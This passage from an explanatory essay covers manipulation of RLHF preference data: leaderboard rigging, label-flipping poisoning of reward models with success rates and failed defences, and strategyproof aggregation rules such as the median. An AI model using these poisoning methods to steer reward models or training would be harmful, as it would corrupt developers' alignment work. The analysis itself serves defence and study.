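Mean win rate was the hardest to rig because it required the most tasks, even though software easily found the best set of tasks. Suppose the leading model beats 95 percent of its rivals on an average task, and the target beats 50 percent on every task. If the developer brings the target to first place on a share s of the tasks, its win rate rises to about 0.5 + 0.5s, so s must be 0.9 to match the leader's 0.95. Under pairwise majority, the target only has to match or beat each rival on half the tasks, so bringing it to first place on half of them is always enough.

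The Borda rule therefore does well against an outsider who wants to lift an average candidate to the top, but badly against a single voter in a close election. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task's data gives a perfect score on that task and doesn't lower scores on other tasks, which makes manipulation easier for the developer than it would be in reality. Models already near the top also need to train on fewer tasks. On the MMLU leaderboard, training on five subjects or fewer was enough for 5 percent of the models under mean win rate and 14 percent under the mean score.

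### Altered labels in reward-model data

The main evidence on reward models themselves comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It studies an attacker who can reverse a limited number of preference labels but cannot change the responses. The attacker wants the reward model to give a particular response a high or low score.

In their language-model experiment, they trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on the harmlessness labels of a public dataset with 30,000 comparisons. Altering about 90 labels (0.3 percent) was enough to promote or demote the target response with a success rate of 100 percent. The target for promotion was the response that the unaltered reward model scored lowest. They then used reward models trained on altered labels to push a language model towards a randomly chosen response. It gave this response less than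 1 percent of the time without an attack, 93 percent of the time with 1 percent of labels altered, and 99 percent of the time with 5 percent altered.

Wu and colleagues attribute this vulnerability partly to the dataset's limited set of prompts and responses, which causes similar answers to recur in many comparisons. Other settings were more robust. In two of three simulated robot tasks, altering 10 percent of the labels gave the attack a success rate only slightly over 50 percent. With product reviews, the attack needed to alter 5 percent of the labels to reach 100 percent success.

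The defences did poorly. For the language model, the researchers tried removing comparisons that looked anomalous or that the reward model fitted worst, and adding randomness to training. None of these had a significant effect, even with only 0.3 percent of the labels altered. Adding randomness helped considerably in two of the robot tasks, but attacks that altered 10 percent of the labels remained fairly successful. The attacks hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on other comparisons, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice them.

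False labels are also hard to spot among honest slips. If about one label in five is a slip, as roughly estimated earlier, 30,000 labels contain about 6,000 slips. The slips are spread over many responses and partly cancel out, but the 90 false labels all favour the same result.

The language-model result comes from a single run on a model released in 2023, and it does not seem to have been replicated on a current model. Theorists have since studied how few labels an attacker needs to change. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider an annotator who can set labels but not change the responses. They assume a linear reward with fixed features, and let the attacker adjust the probability of each label instead of reversing whole labels. Finding the smallest change to the labels that achieves the attack is then a convex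 optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. When a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, many sets of labels lead to the same scores, and the attacker can pick the set that requires the least change.

The problem becomes NP-hard when the attacker must reverse whole labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the linear case the paper studies, each reversed label shifts the training objective's gradient by a fixed amount. The attacker needs a set of shifts with a particular total, which resembles the Partition problem.

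This hardness offers little protection, because an attacker rarely needs the exact total. Yang and colleagues show that a total close to the target produces a language model close to the one the attacker wants, and they give approximate methods for the attack that provably work under certain conditions. Their lower bound on the number of reversed labels is more reassuring, since it grows in proportion to the gradient the attacker has to cancel. In general, an attack requires more reversed labels when its goal is further from what honest labels would produce.

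Developers may also get better defences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of reversed labels, including ones an attacker chose.

### A rater who controls only their own labels

An attacker who can alter any label in the dataset is far more powerful than a rater. Wu and colleagues' attacker could pick the 90 most useful comparisons out of 30,000. A rater who labels 1 percent of the comparisons, assigned at random by the developer, would expect to receive about one of those 90. Less useful comparisons might also work, but the dataset would need to contain about 9,000 suitable ones for the rater to expect to receive 90. Random assignment no longer limits raters if they can choose which prompts to label.

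Wu and colleagues ran the closest experimental test, in which the attacker could see and change only part of the dataset. The attacker's success rate fell fairly slowly as that part shrank. But the test used simulated robots and video games, not language models, and the attackers could alter between 1 and 10 percent of all labels, which is more than most individual raters supply.

One could therefore argue that computational complexity hardly matters, because raters don't know each other's labels and can't choose what they label. This argument is convincing for a lone rater, because manipulation is computationally easy under both the Borda and Copeland rules, so only these other obstacles remain. A developer can strengthen them by keeping labels private and assigning comparisons at random.

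Random assignment seems more dependable than raters' ignorance. Quite crude information can be enough to overcome ignorance, as in the cases of rater 3 and the neural networks, and a developer who publishes a dataset gives later raters a good idea of how people label. Random assignment limits a rater's influence even if the rater knows everything. Collecting several labels for each pair and keeping the majority strengthens this protection. If three randomly chosen raters label each pair and the honest ones always agree, a coalition of 20 percent of the raters decides about 10 percent of the pairs, and a coalition of 1 percent decides about 0.03 percent. On pairs that divide honest raters, a single dishonest label can still decide the majority.

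Random assignment does less against a rater with a broad aim. Someone who wants every answer to be more permissive doesn't need particular comparisons, and can pick the more permissive response whatever the developer assigns. The effect is roughly in proportion to the rater's share of the labels, so it matters most where the others are almost evenly split. (In the worst case, theorists have proved that even one strategic rater can ruin the trained model's behaviour.)

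Neither protection helps much against a labelling firm that supplies most of a developer's raters. The firm sees its staff's labels before delivering them, and it receives most of the comparisons however the developer assigns them.

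## Can a shared axis remove the reason to misreport?

Random assignment and private labels make a useful lie harder to carry out, but a rater may still want to lie. Under a strategyproof rule, lying doesn't help a rater, however much they know or however fast they can compute. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost no rules are strategyproof when raters may hold any preferences, but the median rule is strategyproof if they share an axis. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't apply the median rule, and training on majority labels applies it only under strict conditions.

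### Why nobody gains by lying to the median rule

Suppose an odd number of raters each report a peak, and the rule picks the middle one. Setting aside any one rater's peak leaves an even number of other peaks, so two of them are in the middle when ordered from left to right. Call these L and R.

- If the rater reports a peak between L and R, that peak is the median.
- If the rater reports a peak to the left of L, the median is L.
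- If the rater reports a peak to the right of R, the median is R.

The rater can therefore get any response from L to R, but no others. If their true peak is in this range, reporting it honestly gets them that response. If their peak is to the left of L, an honest report gets them L, which is the best response in the range because they like responses less the further right of their peak they are. The same argument applies to a peak to the right of R.

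In the painkiller example, raters 1 and 2 both have the peak d, so rater 3's range contains only d. If their peaks were b and d instead, rater 3 could obtain b, c or d, and would get c by reporting c.

Coalitions can't gain by misreporting either. Suppose a coalition moves the median from m to a response further right. For the median to move, at least one member with a true peak at m or to its left must have reported a peak to the right of m. That member prefers m to the new winner, so the lie made them worse off. This assumes that members care about the outcome. A labelling firm that pays its staff to report the firm's peak can still move the median.

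Protection against manipulation by groups matters more as the number of raters grows. *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) considers a population so large that no individual can affect the result. Every rule that treats people alike is then strategyproof for individuals, but groups can still manipulate some of these rules.

### Moulin's family of rules

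In 1980, Hervé Moulin described a family of rules with this property. With n raters, the developer adds n−1 fixed peaks that belong to nobody, so that the total is always odd, and takes the median of the fixed and reported peaks together. Moulin proved that this family includes every strategyproof rule that uses only the reported peaks, treats all raters alike and never picks a response when everyone would prefer another. Weymark (2011), in *A Unified Approach to Strategy-Proofness for Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results for any set of points on a line, including a short list of responses.

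The fixed peaks let a developer favour part of the axis without giving any rater a reason to lie. With three raters there are two fixed peaks. If one is at a and the other at e, the rule picks the ordinary median of the raters' peaks. If both are at c, the rule picks c unless all three raters' peaks are on the same side of c.

With 101 raters, a developer could add 75 fixed peaks at the cautious end and 25 at the permissive end. The winner is the median of all 201 peaks, which is the 26th most cautious peak that the raters reported. At least 76 raters therefore reported a peak at least as permissive as the winner, so the rule in effect requires a three-quarters majority for permissive answers.

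Rules like these need preferences to have a suitable structure. Chatterji and Massó (2018) proved a converse for rich sets of preferences in *On Strategy-Proofness and the Salience of Single-Peakedness*. If a strategyproof rule depends only on people's favourites, not on who holds them, and selects any option that is everyone's favourite, the preferences must satisfy a variant of single-peakedness.

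### Why averages invite exaggeration

Suppose three raters place the ideal answer at 4, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 (most cautious) to 10 (most permissive). The average is 6 and the median is 5.

If the developer uses the average, the rater at 5 can report 2 instead. The average falls to (4 + 2 + 9)/3 = 5, which is what this rater wants. Under the median rule, the same lie moves the result away from what the rater wants, because the median of 4, 2 and 9 is 4, while the median with an honest report is 5.

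The other two raters can exaggerate as well. If they report 0 and 10 while the rater at 5 reports 5, no one can do better by changing their own report. The average is now 5, which happens to be the median of the true peaks. That outcome is reasonable, but the reports make the group look far more divided than it is, which would mislead a developer who used them to study what raters think.

The median resists exaggeration because it uses only the order of the reports. As a result, it also ignores how strongly people feel.

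### When majority labels give the median

A developer can apply the median rule without asking raters for their peaks. Suppose an odd number of raters each label every pair, all their ballots fit the axis, and the developer trains on the majority's choice for each pair. The median peak is then the Condorcet winner, so it gets the top score. If a rater's ballot must fit the axis, the rater can affect the winner only through the peak on that ballot, so lying doesn't help.

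Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, give another reason to favour majorities. They require a voting rule to resist manipulation by coalitions, to treat all voters equally and all options equally, and to meet three further standard conditions. If any rule meets all these requirements on a given set of preferences, majority rule is the only one that does.

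The protection can fail if raters are allowed to submit labels that don't fit the axis. Suppose three raters judge responses b, c and d from the painkiller list, and their true preferences all fit the axis.

| | Honest ballots | After rater 1 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | b c d | b d c |
| Rater 2 | c b d | c b d |
| Rater 3 | d c b | d c b |
| b against c | c wins 2–1 | c wins 2–1 |
| c against d | c wins 2–1 | d wins 2–1 |
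| b against d | b wins 2–1 | b wins 2–1 |

With honest ballots, c wins both its comparisons. Rater 1's false label creates a cycle in which each response wins once, so all three get the same score. If the developer breaks ties alphabetically, rater 1's favourite, b, wins.

In this case, the developer could reject rater 1's ballot because it ranks the middle response last. That check doesn't work if different raters label different pairs. Suppose rater 1 labels only c against d, rater 2 only b against d, and rater 3 only b against c. Honest labels again make c the winner, and the same false label from rater 1 again creates the cycle. However, rater 1 now submits only the label d over c, which fits the axis because a rater whose peak is d would give it too.

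### The axis has to be fixed in advance

A shared axis isn't enough to remove the reason to misreport if no one specifies the axis. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011), in *Manipulation and Single-Peakedness*, assume that everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same ordering of the options, but leave that ordering unspecified. They prove that any rule that neither individuals nor coalitions can manipulate must then be a dictatorship. They also prove that under any non-dictatorial rule in this setting, honest reporting can't always be every voter's best strategy.

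The median rule avoids this result because it uses an ordering fixed before the vote. Using only the raters' peaks isn't enough, since plurality does that too, and in Conitzer and Walsh's example a voter gains by lying under it even though all three voters' preferences can fit the axis a, b, c.

A developer might try to infer the axis from the ballots and then take the median. In the example above, rater 1's lie makes this impossible, because b, c and d then each come last on one ballot, so no axis fits. The developer would need another way to choose a winner, and the theorem implies that any non-dictatorial method leaves some opportunity to manipulate.

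So the developer has to put the responses to each prompt in order before collecting labels. This may be easy for drug doses, but it isn't clear what the axis would be for summaries of a novel. Whoever sets the order also gains influence, since moving a response along the axis can change which response is the median.

### What a maverick can do to the median

The proof for the median rule uses only the preferences of the rater who is thinking of lying, so even if some raters are mavericks, all the others still do best by being honest. This guarantee is more robust to mavericks than the computational results, some of which change completely with a single maverick.

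The mavericks themselves may gain by lying. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that a single maverick can move the winner from the median to an extreme, even in arbitrarily large electorates. Suppose 50 raters have the peak c and another 50 have the peak e. The last rater, a maverick, ranks the responses a, e, b, c, d, because they like a plain refusal (a) best but prefer the bare dose (e) to anything hedged. If this rater truthfully reports a as their peak, the median is c, but they can make it e, which they prefer, by reporting e.

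The maverick could do this because there was a gap between the other raters' two middle peaks. If both had been at c, the maverick could not have changed the outcome with any report. A lone maverick can therefore do serious damage only when the others split almost evenly into camps that are far apart. A large group of mavericks could do more.

Some mavericks may have single-dipped preferences, with a least favourite point on the axis instead of a peak. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) describes strategyproof rules for groups that include both these people and single-peaked ones. In the last step of these rules, the single-dipped people report their least favourite points, and their reports are used to choose between preselected options.

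### Raters who care about several features

A reward model must also score responses to new prompts, for which no rater has reported a peak. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the median to raters' preferences over features of responses. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A strategic rater labels comparisons as if their weights were different, so that the trained model scores better on their true weights.

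They first show that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters can be manipulated. One estimates each rater's weights separately and picks the behaviour with the highest total reward. Suppose the possible responses are y, with features (½, ½), and z, with features (¾, 0). Rater 1 has weights (1, 0) and rater 2 has weights (0, 1).

- With honest reports, y is worth ½ to each rater, for a total of 1, and z is worth ¾ in total. The method picks y.
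- If rater 1 reports the weights (1, −1), the reported total for y falls to ½ while z stays at ¾. The method picks z, and rater 1 gets ¾ instead of ½.

The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. Rater 1 can manipulate it with the same lie if rater 2 has weights (½, ½), because the lie makes rater 1 appear to get nothing from y.

One rater's misreport can eliminate almost all the value that the raters would otherwise get. Suppose ten raters each value response y at about 0.1 and z at 0, while an eleventh values z at 0.01 and y at 0. The total value is about 1 for y and 0.01 for z. Response z also has a lot of a feature that no rater cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows, the reported total for z rises just above the total for y, and the method picks z, which has about 1% of the value of y.

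This example depends on the ten honest raters having weak preferences, so that one rater who claims a strong preference counts as much as all of them together. It proves that the method has no worst-case guarantee, but doesn't show that a typical liar would do this much harm.

### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable welfare (the raters' average reward). A training method that was strategyproof for unrestricted preferences would give a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard's theorems show that very few such rules exist.

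An example shows why the remaining rules do badly. Ten raters each have a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. All ten value a compromise response at 0.99, so it is worth 9.9 in total, while each favourite is worth only about 1. A rule that follows a single rater, whether fixed or chosen at random, always picks that rater's favourite instead of the compromise. A rule that decides between two fixed responses can pick the compromise only if it is one of the two, which is unlikely when the list of responses is long.

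A shared axis rules this case out. A rater's second choice must be next to their favourite on the axis. The compromise has only two neighbours, so the raters who rank it second can have at most two different favourites.

On a shared axis, the median rule gives the highest total welfare if every rater loses the same amount for each step away from their peak, because the median minimises the sum of the distances to the peaks. But if some raters care more than others, the loss of welfare can again be large. Suppose 51 raters value a at 0.01 and b at 0, while 49 value b at 1 and a at 0. The median rule picks a, for a total welfare of 0.51, although b would give 49.

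### A median for every feature

To avoid the general limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict which behaviours the trained model can choose from. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that best explain a rater's labels.)

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's labels, using the Bradley–Terry model.
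2. Around each estimate, mark out the region that probably contains the rater's reported weights. The region shrinks as the rater supplies more labels.
3. Consider every way of choosing one point from each rater's region. For each choice, take the median weight on the first feature, then the median weight on the second, and so on.
4. Judge each possible behaviour by its lowest reward under any of these median weights, and pick the behaviour for which this is highest.

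Suppose for now that the developer knows the reported weights exactly. Three raters care about two features, caution and detail. Their weights are (2, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, 0.5), so the medians are 1 for caution and 0.5 for detail. Both are positive, so the model becomes as cautious and as detailed as possible. Rater 1 dislikes detail and might report −100 for it instead of −1. The median for detail would stay at 0.5, while the average would fall from about 0.8 to about −32.

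Each feature thus acts as a separate axis, with the raters' weights as positions on it. Only the sign of the median weight affects the result, so raters are in effect voting on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. A rater who wants more detail, for example, gains nothing by misreporting that preference.

This argument works only if the model can choose each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average features the model can achieve fill a box, so every combination of low and high values is possible. Without this assumption, raters can manipulate the median even when the weights are known exactly. Suppose the model can only choose between the earlier responses y, with features (½, ½), and z, with features (¾, 0).

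| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Value of y | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.95 | **2.25** |
| Rater 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.40** | 0.15 |
| Median weights | 1 | 0.6 | **0.80** | 0.75 |
| Median weights if rater 1 reports 3 and 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.80 | **2.25** |

If all three raters report their weights honestly, the median weights rank y above z, although two of the raters prefer z. Rater 1 can make z win by exaggerating the first weight. Language models seem likely to violate the box assumption often. For example, a reply can't be both very short and very detailed.

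Even with a box, coalitions can gain by trading votes. Suppose each feature can range from −1 to 1, and three raters have weights (5, −1), (−1, 5) and (−1, −1). The median weight is −1 for both features, so the model sets both features to −1. This gives the first two raters −4 each. If they both report positive weights on both features, the model sets both features to 1 and they get 4 each. On a single axis, the median rule prevents this because there is only one issue, so a coalition has no votes to trade.

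### What the guarantees require

In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, and the algorithm is then only approximately strategyproof. If a rater slightly favours more detail, a few noisy labels may make it look as if they want less. Exaggerating makes the sign clearer, so it can help a little. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rater gains no more than

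C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by lying. Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of labels per rater, and C a constant. The factor κ is large if some of the model's possible behaviours differ in ways that the rater's comparisons hardly tested. To halve this bound, each rater has to supply about four times as many labels.

They also bound how far the trained model falls short of the best possible average reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

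√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate in the direction of their true preferences. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If a developer goes from 10 raters to 100, each rater has to supply 100 times as many labels to keep the second term from growing, which makes 1,000 times as many labels in total.

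The first term also needs a condition that is missing from the theorem. The proof assumes that the median weight is close to the average weight when there are many raters, which is reasonable if the weights are spread evenly around their average. But suppose 60 percent of raters put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40 percent put a weight of 2 on it. The average is 0.2, so more of the feature would raise total welfare. The median is −1, so the algorithm gives as little of it as possible, and adding raters doesn't help. The median has the same weakness on a single axis, where it doesn't reflect how much more a minority cares.

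### When the model samples its answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that ordinary training on pooled labels can be strategyproof without a shared axis, and without the special algorithm that the results discussed so far suggest is needed to remove the reason to lie. Their result requires that raters always pick the response they prefer, that the model in use chooses between the same kinds of pairs that raters labelled, and that it chooses at random with the probabilities fitted in training.

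They too assume that raters' utilities are weighted sums of features. For pair i, let αᵢ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, μᵢ the share of labels that favour the first, and pᵢ the probability that the trained model picks the first. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss,

Σ μᵢ · αᵢ = Σ pᵢ · αᵢ.

If we multiply both sides of the equation by a rater's weights, each αᵢ becomes the difference in that rater's utility between the two responses. The rater therefore gets the same expected utility from the model as from a lottery that answers each question by picking a random rater and following their label. Under that lottery, a false label only makes the outcome worse for the rater who gave it.

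This result and the Borda result both follow from the same property of the loss, that predicted wins match actual wins. They seem to conflict, since rater 3 in the painkiller example gained by lying under the Borda rule, but they differ in what happens after training. In the Borda example, the response with the most points always wins, whereas in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, support for a response raises its chance of appearing.

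Suppose the trained model gets a random pair of painkiller responses and picks one with the fitted probability. Its chance of giving each response is then that response's Borda points divided by the total, 30. With honest ballots, the points for a to e are 2, 5, 10, 11 and 2. The false ballot changes them to 3, 6, 10, 9 and 2. This lowers the chance of d by 2/30 and raises the chances of a and b, both of which rater 3 likes less than d, by 1/30 each. The chance of c, rater 3's favourite, doesn't change.

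The reason to misreport therefore depends on how strongly the model favours high scores. Suppose rater 3 values c at 4, d at 3, b at 2, a at 1 and e at 0. The table gives the expected value to rater 3 of the model's answer. In the middle three rows, the model starts equally likely to give each of the five responses, and further training multiplies each probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score, worked out earlier with λ = 1.

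| How the model answers | Honest ballot | False ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from a random pair with the fitted probability | **2.8** | 2.7 |
| Samples from all five, β = 1 | **3.0** | 2.9 |
| Samples from all five, β = 2 | 3.3 | **3.4** |
| Samples from all five, β = 10 | 3.1 | **3.9** |
| Always gives the top-scoring response | 3.0 | **4.0** |

The lie starts to benefit the rater somewhere between β = 1 and β = 2. Developers train language models to score higher, not to reproduce the raters' disagreements, so many deployed models are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

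The condition about pairs is also hard to meet. Suppose raters label all ten pairs, but the finished model only has to choose between c and d. With the same scores, rater 3's false ballot raises the chance of c from 43 to 56 percent. The false labels on d against a and b lower d's score, and they don't hurt rater 3 because the model never has to choose between d and either a or b. Something similar may happen in ordinary training, because a model stops producing poor responses as it improves and is left choosing mostly between good ones.

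Noise in raters' labels restores the incentive to exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters sometimes pick the response they like less. A rater who never does so has more influence on the outcome, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in this setting, exaggerating more always increases the rater's gain. It seems harsh to call this lying if the noise comes from slips of attention, since the rater is only being careful. The gain also shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. But if about one label in five is a slip, as estimated earlier, an ordinary rater's labels favour the preferred response by 80 to 20, and a perfectly consistent rater has about two thirds more influence.

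### What sampling costs

A model that follows a random rater on each question often gives the less popular answer. If 80 percent of raters prefer one response and everyone cares equally, always giving that response is best, but the model gives it only 80 percent of the time. It achieves 60 percent of the possible improvement over choosing a response at random. Whenever everyone cares equally, this share equals the *majority margin*, the gap between the shares of raters on the two sides.

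Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss in four datasets, in each case as a share of the best achievable improvement over picking at random.

| Dataset | Majority margin, averaged over questions | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |
| Food donation | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |

The loss estimated from the margin alone is 40 percent for Community Alignment, the only one of the four that concerns language models. The measured loss is smaller, presumably because raters agree more on the questions that matter most to them. The loss can be arbitrarily large if most raters have a weak preference and a few have a strong one in the opposite direction, because following a random rater then usually serves the weak preference.

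Part of this loss is avoidable. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, any rule that settles each question by a vote is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for a response never hurts it and a unanimous vote always decides. Majority voting qualifies, so a developer who meets their conditions could train on majority labels and lose nothing when everyone cares equally. Lying about b, c and d would no longer help rater 1, because it would replace some chance of c with the same chance of d, which rater 1 likes least. But a minority that loses every vote would never get the answer it wants. Following a random rater gives that minority its answer some of the time, and of the methods compared on the four datasets, it spread welfare most evenly when raters' choices were nearly noiseless.
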